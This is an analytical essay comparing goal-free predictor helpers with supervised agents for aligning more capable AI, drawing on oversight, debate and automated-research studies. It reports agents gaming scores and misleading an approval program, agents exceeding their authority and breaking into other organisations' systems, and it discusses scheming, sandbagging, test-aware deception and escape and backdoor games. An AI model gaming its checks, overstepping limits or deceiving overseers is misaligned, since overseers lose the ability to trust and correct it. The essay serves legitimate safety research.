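The helper may only need to be capable enough to help align the next agent. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that each generation of AI only has to align a slightly more capable successor, so no system has to align one vastly smarter than itself. As with Carlsmith's minimal superintelligence, a helper without goals would only have to help align the first agent in this sequence.

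Engels and colleagues analyse chains of this kind mathematically. Each system oversees the next, and every step has to succeed. In the simplest case, extra general ability is worth the same to both sides. If n equal steps cover a total gap of D points and the overseer's advantage at equal ability is c points, the chance that the whole chain succeeds is

P = [1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − c)/400))]^n.

With a gap of 400 points and no advantage for the overseer, one step succeeds 9 per cent of the time and two steps only 6 per cent. Each of the two steps is easier, but not by enough to make up for needing both to succeed. If checking gives the overseer a 300-point advantage, one step succeeds 36 per cent of the time, two steps 41 per cent and three steps 38 per cent. Smaller steps therefore help only if the overseer has an advantage when the two sides are equally able.

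Extra steps help more when the gap is large. With a gap of 1,200 points and the same advantage, one step succeeds 0.6 per cent of the time and five steps about 7 per cent, which is still too low to rely on. The formula also assumes that a successful step produces a fully trustworthy overseer. If the checks missed a small flaw in an agent, the agent might pass it on to its successors, and the later steps would be less reliable than the formula implies.

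### Arriving in time

A very capable helper is no use if developers build it after the agents. As an invented example, suppose that human researchers start working on how to align superintelligent agents in January 2027 and would need ten years without help, but that developers will build such agents in January 2031.

| Helper | Years' worth of work done by January 2031 |
|---|---|
| none | 4 |
| doubles the pace from January 2028 | 7 |
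| triples the pace from January 2028 | 10 |
| triples the pace from January 2029 | 8 |
| multiplies the pace by ten from January 2032 | 4 |

The helper that triples the pace of research is barely good enough if it arrives in 2028. If it arrives a year later, researchers will still need another eight months when the agents appear, so an eight-month pause in building agents would help as much as getting the helper a year earlier. The modest helper in 2028 does nearly as much good as the better one in 2029, which is a reason to release weak versions early if they are safe.

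The example treats alignment research as work that researchers can add up year by year. But they may be unable to do some of it until they have fairly advanced agents to study, and the first eight years' worth may give little protection until they finish the rest. Research that produces useful safeguards along the way would make a helper's late arrival less harmful.

Being late also makes a helper weaker relative to the agents. In his talk, Bengio cited a finding by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete was doubling about every seven months. Length here means the time a person would need. At that rate, an agent could complete tasks about 3.3 times as long as an agent from a year earlier could. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) put the doubling time at roughly four months, which would make them eight times as long.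 So a helper that stays one year behind the best agents faces a larger gap when progress is faster.

LawZero's plan has several stages, and each takes time. TRT World quotes Bengio as saying that LawZero aims to demonstrate the method first, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training on the scale of the leading models. LawZero's new government funding should speed this up. But as of July 2026, Bengio and colleagues had still not given an algorithm for contextualization, while a company training agents already has a working method and can go straight to a larger model.

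Developers also have to use the helpers' work. Scalable oversight protocols are methods for supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors. Researchers have made progress with them in limited settings, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production. Companies may have good reasons to wait, such as weak results or cost, and some may use the protocols without publishing that they do. Still, this record suggests that a method can exist for years before it affects how companies build agents.

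### Weak teachers and strong students

Burns and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, tested whether a weak model could teach a strong one. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it answer new questions, often wrongly. They then trained a much larger model on the small model's answers. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct answers. They measured the share of the performance gap that the strong student recovered:

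share recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct answers − teacher's score).

For example, if the teacher scores 60, the student 75 and the model trained on correct answers 90, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that only copied its teacher would score 60 and recover none of it.

The students almost always did better than their teachers, but the effect of a wider gap depended on the task. On 22 collections of language questions, a student at the level of GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was at the level of GPT-2, and larger students recovered more. On chess puzzles, by contrast, a student could recover more than 40 per cent of the gap when its teacher was only slightly weaker, but almost nothing with the weakest teachers. When predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only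 about 10 per cent, and almost never more than 20 per cent even when the gap was small. This task is the closest of the three to how companies train assistants, so the poor result matters more than the good one on language questions.

Burns and colleagues also tried training a chain of models on the chess puzzles, each teaching the next. Adding two intermediate models made the final student much better. The same method helped only slightly on language questions and did not help with people's preferences. These results partly support the idea that early help accumulates, and they fit the calculation above, in which small steps help only in some conditions.

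Burns and colleagues got a larger improvement on language questions by rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they differed from the teacher's. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, the typical share recovered rose from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent. The student evidently had much more knowledge than the teacher's labels contained, and the training mainly had to avoid replacing this knowledge with the teacher's mistakes.

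These experiments are easier than the real problem in two ways. The students had learned from text by people who could already do the tasks, but no one has written text that shows superhuman performance. The students also had no reason to resist their teachers. The results are therefore evidence about whether weak supervision can bring out a strong model's abilities, but not much evidence about whether a weak helper can catch a strong agent deceiving it.

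*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves limits on how well a student can do with a weak teacher, and concludes that the teacher must be accurate on new cases and well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often it is right. Scientist AI is trained to give calibrated probabilities, so it might be a better teacher than an equally able model trained to imitate people, but nobody has tested this.

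### Debates and oversight games

Debate is another way to help a weak judge. In the usual form, two strong models argue for opposite answers and a weaker model or a person decides between them. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which one strong model argues for an answer with no opponent.

Elasky and colleagues recount that in early experiments, such as those by Khan and colleagues (2024), debate often beat consultancy when the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not see. The advantage shrank when the judge could read the passage too. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found smaller gains in mathematics, programming and logic, where weak judges had all the information but less ability. Much of the early success therefore came from giving the judge missing information rather than from making up for a gap in ability.

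Engels and colleagues measured the effect of the gap more directly. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to prevent this. They gave each model an Elo rating in each role and fitted lines to show how these ratings rose with the model's general ability, as measured by people's votes on chatbot answers. They used the lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed against an opponent rated 400 points higher in general ability than the first overseer, with the best number of intermediate steps.

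| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a gap of 400 | Who gains more from general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | find the one hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% | overseer |
| Debate | decide which debater is right | 51.7% | overseer |
| Backdoor code | spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% | opponent |
| Wargames | stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% | overseer |

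The figure for debate is much higher than the others, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. So none of the four estimates is encouraging, and Engels and colleagues expect success to fall further against stronger opponents.

In debate and the wargames, the fitted lines are more encouraging than the estimated success rates, because more capable overseers did better while more capable opponents did not. A developer could then improve oversight by making the helper more capable, even if the agents improved just as quickly. In the programming game, more capable opponents won more often, but only because more of their hidden faults worked. They were no better at hiding the faults that worked. Even the strongest opponents won only about half their games against the weakest overseers, which is hard to reconcile with the overseer's estimated success rate of 10 per cent, an estimate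 that depends heavily on the fitted lines.

The games were also much simpler than real oversight. Engels and colleagues asked the models to play the opponent without training them to do it well, and the models are now well out of date. In the wargames, another language model decided whether the AI had escaped. Its judgements may explain why stronger opponents did no better, since writing a convincing escape plan is different from carrying one out.

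### Results from 2026

Elasky and colleagues tested a modified form of debate. A strong model proposed a solution, a critic (another copy of the same model) said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this with consultancy for five pairs of models, using a measure that gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect solutions.

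| Stronger model | Weaker judge | Problems each solves alone | Gain from a critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% and 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% and 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% and 65.2% | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the instructions |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% and 52.0% | no clear gain |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% and 59.0% | no clear gain |

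The critic helped in the two pairs with the largest gaps between the judge and the system it judged, so such a gap does not by itself make outside help useless. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the pairs with no gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the critic's objections without checking them. A single criticism gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit.

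This supports the claim that a helper has to be better than human researchers, not better than the agent. If people are the judges, a predictor could help by spotting errors better than they do. However, the critics in these experiments were as capable as the models they criticised, so the results don't show whether a critic much weaker than the agent would still be better than the judge. There were also only five pairs. The two with the largest gaps worked on logic puzzles and the other three worked on programming, so the kind of problem may explain some of the difference.

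*FormalJudge* (2026) varied the gap more systematically. In 16 pairings, models of four sizes, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, judged whether agents of the same four sizes had been deceptive. As the objection about ability predicts, ordinary language-model judges were less accurate when the agents were larger, and smaller judges did worse than larger ones. Asking the judges to reason step by step did not reliably help.

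The same study tested judges that used formal verification, in which software checks whether precisely stated conditions hold. Even the smallest of these judges did well at judging the largest agents, and far better than the best ordinary judge. A weak helper can therefore make up for a large gap in ability by using software whose reliability doesn't depend on the helper. Someone still has to state the right conditions, which is much easier for a claim such as "the agent ran the test" than for a claim that a superintelligent agent will remain honest.

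Some monitoring failures have little to do with ability. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine models as monitors on a task with a known best possible score. They fell 30 to 49 points short of it, and the more capable models did not clearly do better, though nine models are too few to reveal anything but a large difference. A program of about 20 lines reached the best score. When seven of the models were also tested with an explicit procedure, their average shortfall dropped from 41 to 16 points. For a task like this, telling the helper what to look for improves monitoring more than making the helper more intelligent.

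How much a supervisor reasons may also affect how well it does. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), models watched agents and tried to step in before the agents did damage. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model, did about as well as the best supervisor, Gemini 3.8 Flash. These two also reasoned the most at each checkpoint, writing roughly six to nine times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol did at its highest setting. The result shows that a small model can be a good supervisor, but not that it can supervise a stronger agent, because all the agents that failed were among the weaker ones in the study.

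A judge may also become less reliable when developers use it to train the agent, because training favours answers that the judge wrongly accepts. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that within one family of models, this tended to happen faster with weaker judges. Most of the other experiments from 2026 measured only how well judges did against fixed models, so they probably overestimate how reliable a weak helper would be during training.

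### Results that would refute the objection

To test the objection, researchers could keep one helper fixed and use it on a series of increasingly capable agents. People would look for known flaws in each agent's work, half of them with the helper and half without. If the helper raised people's success rate by 20 percentage points against the weakest agent and by about as much against the strongest, the objection would be wrong over that range. If the benefit steadily fell to zero, the objection would be right for that helper and that kind of work. The helper's own success rate would not settle the matter, because a helper that usually misses the flaws can still make people much better at finding them.

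Researchers would need to train the agents to hide flaws, since a model that is only told to hide them may be bad at it. The agents' work should include programs and puzzles, as well as the kind of work that matters most, such as proposals for training a stronger agent. Researchers can't test superintelligent agents before someone builds them, so they would have to rely on the trend among weaker ones. A benefit that stayed level across several large increases in the agents' ability would be good evidence, but it could still disappear at some higher level.

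The objection about timing would be wrong if a predictor without goals measurably sped up alignment research while there was still time to use the results. Early evidence against the objection would be a predictor, trained by Scientist AI's method, that could forecast the results of unpublished alignment experiments as well as that year's best agents. If it could match only the agents of two years earlier, that gap would show how much developers would have to slow down for the predictor to catch up. The objection would be right if companies built superintelligent agents before contextualization had a working algorithm.

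## The view that supervised agents can do the helping

Leading AI companies have agents that can already write code and run experiments, and they plan to use these agents, under human supervision, to help align the more capable ones that follow. A helper without goals will be less needed if this plan works, and more valuable if it fails because people can't trust what the agents produce.

In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic notes that leading models now help to develop their successors, and asks whether they could also speed up alignment research and even help to align themselves. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI says it is building an automated AI researcher partly to help with alignment, and hopes to have one by March 2028. OpenAI also admits that it doesn't yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their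 successors with little human involvement.

### Expert-level agents as a first step

Joe Carlsmith makes a detailed case for the plan in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He has since left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, one of the companies pursuing the plan.

Carlsmith's first target is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term he takes from the researcher Jan Leike. It means AI labour that safely does every mental task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He compares two routes to an aligned superintelligence, one where people do all the research themselves and one where they first build an alignment MVP and then use it.

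He argues that the second route is open whenever the first is, because building a trustworthy expert-level researcher is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. The second may also be open when the first is not, since people who can't align a superintelligence directly might still manage to align an expert-level system and then align a superintelligence with its help. Even if both routes are open, he expects the second to be faster, because AI researchers would work quickly and a company could run many of them.

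This is also his answer to the worry that someone has to align the helper first. The helper is about as able as the people checking it, which should make it much easier to align than a superintelligence. People can also keep supervising it. Carlsmith distinguishes an alignment MVP from "hand-off", the point where people no longer do anything meaningful to keep the research sound and safe.

The plan could still fail if the agents scheme against their supervisors, if companies don't give the work enough time and money, or if people can't tell good research from bad. Carlsmith spends most of the essay on the last problem, and divides research into three kinds according to how people judge it.

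- In "number-go-up" research, people check whether a measurement has improved, such as how often a model lies on a fixed test.
- In "normal science", they ask whether an experiment was well designed and whether the explanation fits the data, and they can run further experiments to find out.
- In "conceptual research", they can only think and argue. An example is deciding whether a safety case for a superintelligent agent covers all the ways it could fail.

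Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the first two kinds, since people have a good record of judging such work. He thinks a large amount of automated experimental research could then make the third kind easier to judge. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI system's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could use the system to reach the same results. A method of supervision that worked in this test might also work for alignment research that nobody can yet judge directly.

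### Research that a test can score

Experiments by Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) support Carlsmith's optimism about the first kind of research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, they gave nine Claude agents the problem that Burns and colleagues had studied, which is how to train a strong model using only a weak model's answers. The agents worked with data on which chatbot answers people prefer, a task on which Burns and colleagues' strong models had done badly. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered at most 23 per cent of the performance gap. The agents recovered 97 per cent in five days, for about $18,000.

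The agents' methods did not always work in new settings. Wen and colleagues tested two of them on new data, and one worked for both mathematics and programming, the other only for mathematics. They also tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, which could easily have been chance, though they suspect they applied the method badly.

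The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On the mathematics data, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so they could predict the correct labels without learning anything from the weak model. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty in alignment research has begun to shift from having ideas to designing tests that agents can't exploit.

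*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gave agents a wider range of problems. These were ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes and sent the result to a separate program for scoring. It then tried again, for up to 48 hours in total. The agents could see each other's results but not the test questions, and they could not train the small model to copy a stronger one.

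Like Burns and colleagues, Chen and colleagues scored a method on each test by the share of a gap it closed, in this case the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. Each failure had three to five tests, and they combined the scores with a geometric mean, which is lower when results are uneven. For example, if a method closes 50, 50 and 2 per cent of the gap on three tests, the ordinary average is 34 per cent but the geometric mean is 17 per cent. The geometric mean would be zero if the method made no progress on one of the tests. Chen and colleagues also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

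For each of the ten failures, the agents' highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on another test that the agents had no information about. The methods chosen for further checks worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced nearly all the failures in Petri, an automated audit that tests a model in simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour. All these measurements are proxies for a model's behaviour in real use, and Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

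### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose methods. These people contributed 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures, spending up to eight hours on each, and Chen and colleagues implemented them. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it.

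Chen and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, do not treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers never saw how their ideas performed, so they couldn't revise them, whereas the agents revised theirs many times. The agents' figure is also the highest score among roughly 150 methods, and because the scores are noisy, the highest is partly luck. If 150 methods were equally good and the random error in each score had a standard deviation of about 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average.

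The bar was also low for three of the seven failures, where no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities. On the other four, the agents took longer to pass the best human idea, 8.6 hours on average. Chen and colleagues suggest that researchers at leading companies, with more time and resources, might have had stronger ideas.

They think the result supports a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, not counting the computing for its experiments, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. Once the tests exist, people's advice on where to start seems to add little. The agents did about as well in 30 runs that began from a human idea as in 30 where they chose their own direction.

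Another experiment is closer to what the companies plan. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tested more than 50 sets of training data and raised the early version's score on the Petri audit to 65 per cent. The released Opus 4.8, after all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72 per cent. The result is encouraging, but the two models were very close in ability, and the 65 per cent is a score on the same audit that Sonnet was trying to raise the score on.

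A predictor without goals could have ranked the proposed methods, which might have prevented many failed attempts, but someone would still have had to write and run the code for each method tested. When a test can be used to score solutions, agents therefore save a lot of work compared with people working unaided or with a predictor, as long as the test measures the right thing.

### Research without a fixed score

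Agents have done much worse when no test defined success. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

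The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed hypotheses much like those of the original authors, but tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as substantial findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their budget unspent.

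The authors knew an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But this probably doesn't explain the rejections, because the AI reviewers that the agents consulted never recommended accepting the papers either. Those reviewers raised many of the problems the human authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, even though they needed to change the research.

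So an honest critic would not have been enough to rescue these projects. The agents might have learned from a predictor that their approach had a 5 per cent chance of producing a publishable result, but someone would still have had to think of a better approach. A human researcher who read the same criticism after two days might have thought of one and left the agent to carry it out.

Two papers are a very small sample, but when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, nearly all the same failures appeared. Most of the agents in both their study and the one by Chen and colleagues ran on Claude Opus 4.8. That model could beat human ideas when it had a score to improve, but it failed to identify when an open question needed a different approach.

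OpenAI's account of its research suggests a similar limit. In September 2026 it announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated "research intern", defined as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction". These include tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, people had stepped in at least once in more than half over the previous six months. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Fortune (2026) describes OpenAI's next target, the automated researcher, as a system that could set its own research questions.

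Agents are currently taking over the work of programming and running experiments much faster than the work of judging what to study. This is still valuable help with alignment. But because agents are slower to take over judgement, the plan's success with expert-level research is still a forecast, as is the success of Scientist AI.

### Agents that work against their supervisors

The agents in the study by Chen and colleagues sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods they proposed, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In ten it built training data that imitated a test, and in eight it tried to mislead the program that approved its plans. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating. None of these methods is among the study's reported results.

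The true rate could be higher, since the figure includes only cases the monitor caught. The model that confirmed each case was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have shared some of the agents' blind spots. Chen and colleagues add that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on reward might tamper with the scoring itself.

These agents were trying to get a better score, but Carlsmith is more worried about scheming, in which an agent seeks long-term power and undermines safety research to get it. Such an agent could sabotage its work or hold back good ideas (sandbagging). He sees three ways to get useful research despite this danger. The earliest expert-level agents might not scheme, people might detect and prevent scheming, or people might check the work of scheming agents thoroughly enough to use it safely. He calls the last option scary and wants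 it to be temporary at most.

In 2025 he thought the models of the time were quite unlikely to be scheming. But in 2026 agents at leading laboratories exceeded their authority several times, and some broke into other organisations' systems. After one such attack, on the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its controls.

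These incidents give reason to doubt that a company can keep its agents within bounds while they do research, which the plan requires. They don't show that the agents had long-term plans or were sabotaging alignment research. The company also had to stop some of its work to improve supervision, so supervising agents can slow a company's work.

### When people can't recognise good work

John Wentworth's *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) raises an objection that would apply even if every agent were loyal. People who hire an expert in a field they don't understand may ask for something impossible, misread the answer or hire a fraud. Wentworth expects people who outsource alignment research to be very ignorant clients, and thinks their ignorance will limit the results more than any fault in the AI.

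In his main example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the outcome of an action it has proposed. The model only predicts what text would follow that question on the internet. A colleague examines its internal workings and correctly reports that it isn't trying to deceive anyone, so their manager trusts the answer. But the answer isn't based on what the action would do. Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler than this one and argues that trial and error can't correct them, because the people involved don't know anything has gone wrong.

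The model in this example is a predictor, so the objection applies to helpers without goals as much as to agents. Scientist AI should avoid this mistake because it separates what is true from what people would write, but its users could still ask the wrong question. Suppose developers ask how likely a new agent is to pass next year's honesty tests. The predictor correctly answers 98 per cent, because the agent can recognise when it is being tested, and the developers conclude that the agent is honest. The predictor would only have answered the question, whereas a well-meaning agent might have noticed the developers' mistake and warned them.

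Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute make a related argument in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*. They argue that even if the agents aren't scheming, a laboratory could wrongly conclude that a dangerous successor is safe, because alignment research includes many tasks with no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Other sciences correct such errors over time, but in alignment research the first sign of an error could be the release of a misaligned agent.

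Combining evidence is one of these tasks. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a new agent is scheming, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if it isn't. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1 per cent. But suppose there is a 10 per cent chance, even after seeing the results, that all ten rely on the same false assumption and are worthless. The chance of scheming is then about 5 per cent, or 50 times as high. (The numbers are invented.)

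Agents that share weights and training are likely to share assumptions. In the study by Chen and colleagues, 98 per cent of the methods that agents proposed for reducing sycophancy used the same basic technique, training the model on its own answers that did not flatter the user. This is a reason to give ten papers by copies of one model much less weight than ten independent papers, though it doesn't prove that the copies would make the same mistakes.

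A helper without goals would have most of these problems. All of its answers would come from one set of data and one prior, so their errors could be just as closely related. It could make mistakes unlike those of any human researcher, or rely on arguments that people can't follow. But Bowkis and colleagues also describe a danger that it would avoid. Training an agent on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss, so the remaining errors are unusually hard to find. Scientist AI isn't trained on human approval, so its errors shouldn't be concentrated where reviewers are weakest.

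A later reviewer of Wentworth's essay replies that checking an idea is easier than inventing it. If this were mostly false, the reviewer argues, someone with a correct solution to alignment would be no better at convincing others than someone with a wrong one. This is a good reason to expect some benefit from outsourced research. However, the reviewer attaches conditions, including moving one step at a time and thinking at length about each proposal, which a company in a race may not do.

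Wentworth's remedy is for people to learn more about aligning systems much smarter than themselves. He thinks even partial understanding would make them better clients. This advice is equally good whether they plan to use agents or prefer a predictor.

### What a helper without goals would add

People usually judge research by how its author produced it as well as by its content. Carlsmith compares this to a detective hearing an alibi. A detailed, consistent story is good evidence if the suspect couldn't have invented it, but a superintelligent suspect could, so its story would be worth little as evidence. Likewise, researchers who can't check every step of a colleague's argument often have good evidence that the colleague was trying to get it right, but Carlsmith points out that such evidence may be harder to get for AI systems.

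A helper that people knew had no goals would provide some of it. They would still have to ask whether the helper understood the problem, but not whether it had written its argument to mislead them or withheld a better one. This matters most for conceptual research, where people have little except the argument to judge by, and least for research that a test can score.

The two kinds of helper could also work together. Carlsmith suggests that some alignment research might need only non-agentic systems, and Chen and colleagues propose two such tools. One would forecast whether a training method will work before anyone runs a long experiment. The other would predict new or rare failures in the next generation of models from what people knew about earlier generations. Both tasks require accurate probabilities, but neither requires a forecaster with goals.

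Suppose agents have produced 20 training methods for their successor, all of which pass every available test, and the laboratory has to choose one. If the laboratory asks another agent for advice, that agent might deliberately recommend a method with a flaw that no test reveals. A predictor without goals might recommend the same method by mistake, but it would have no motive to do so deliberately.
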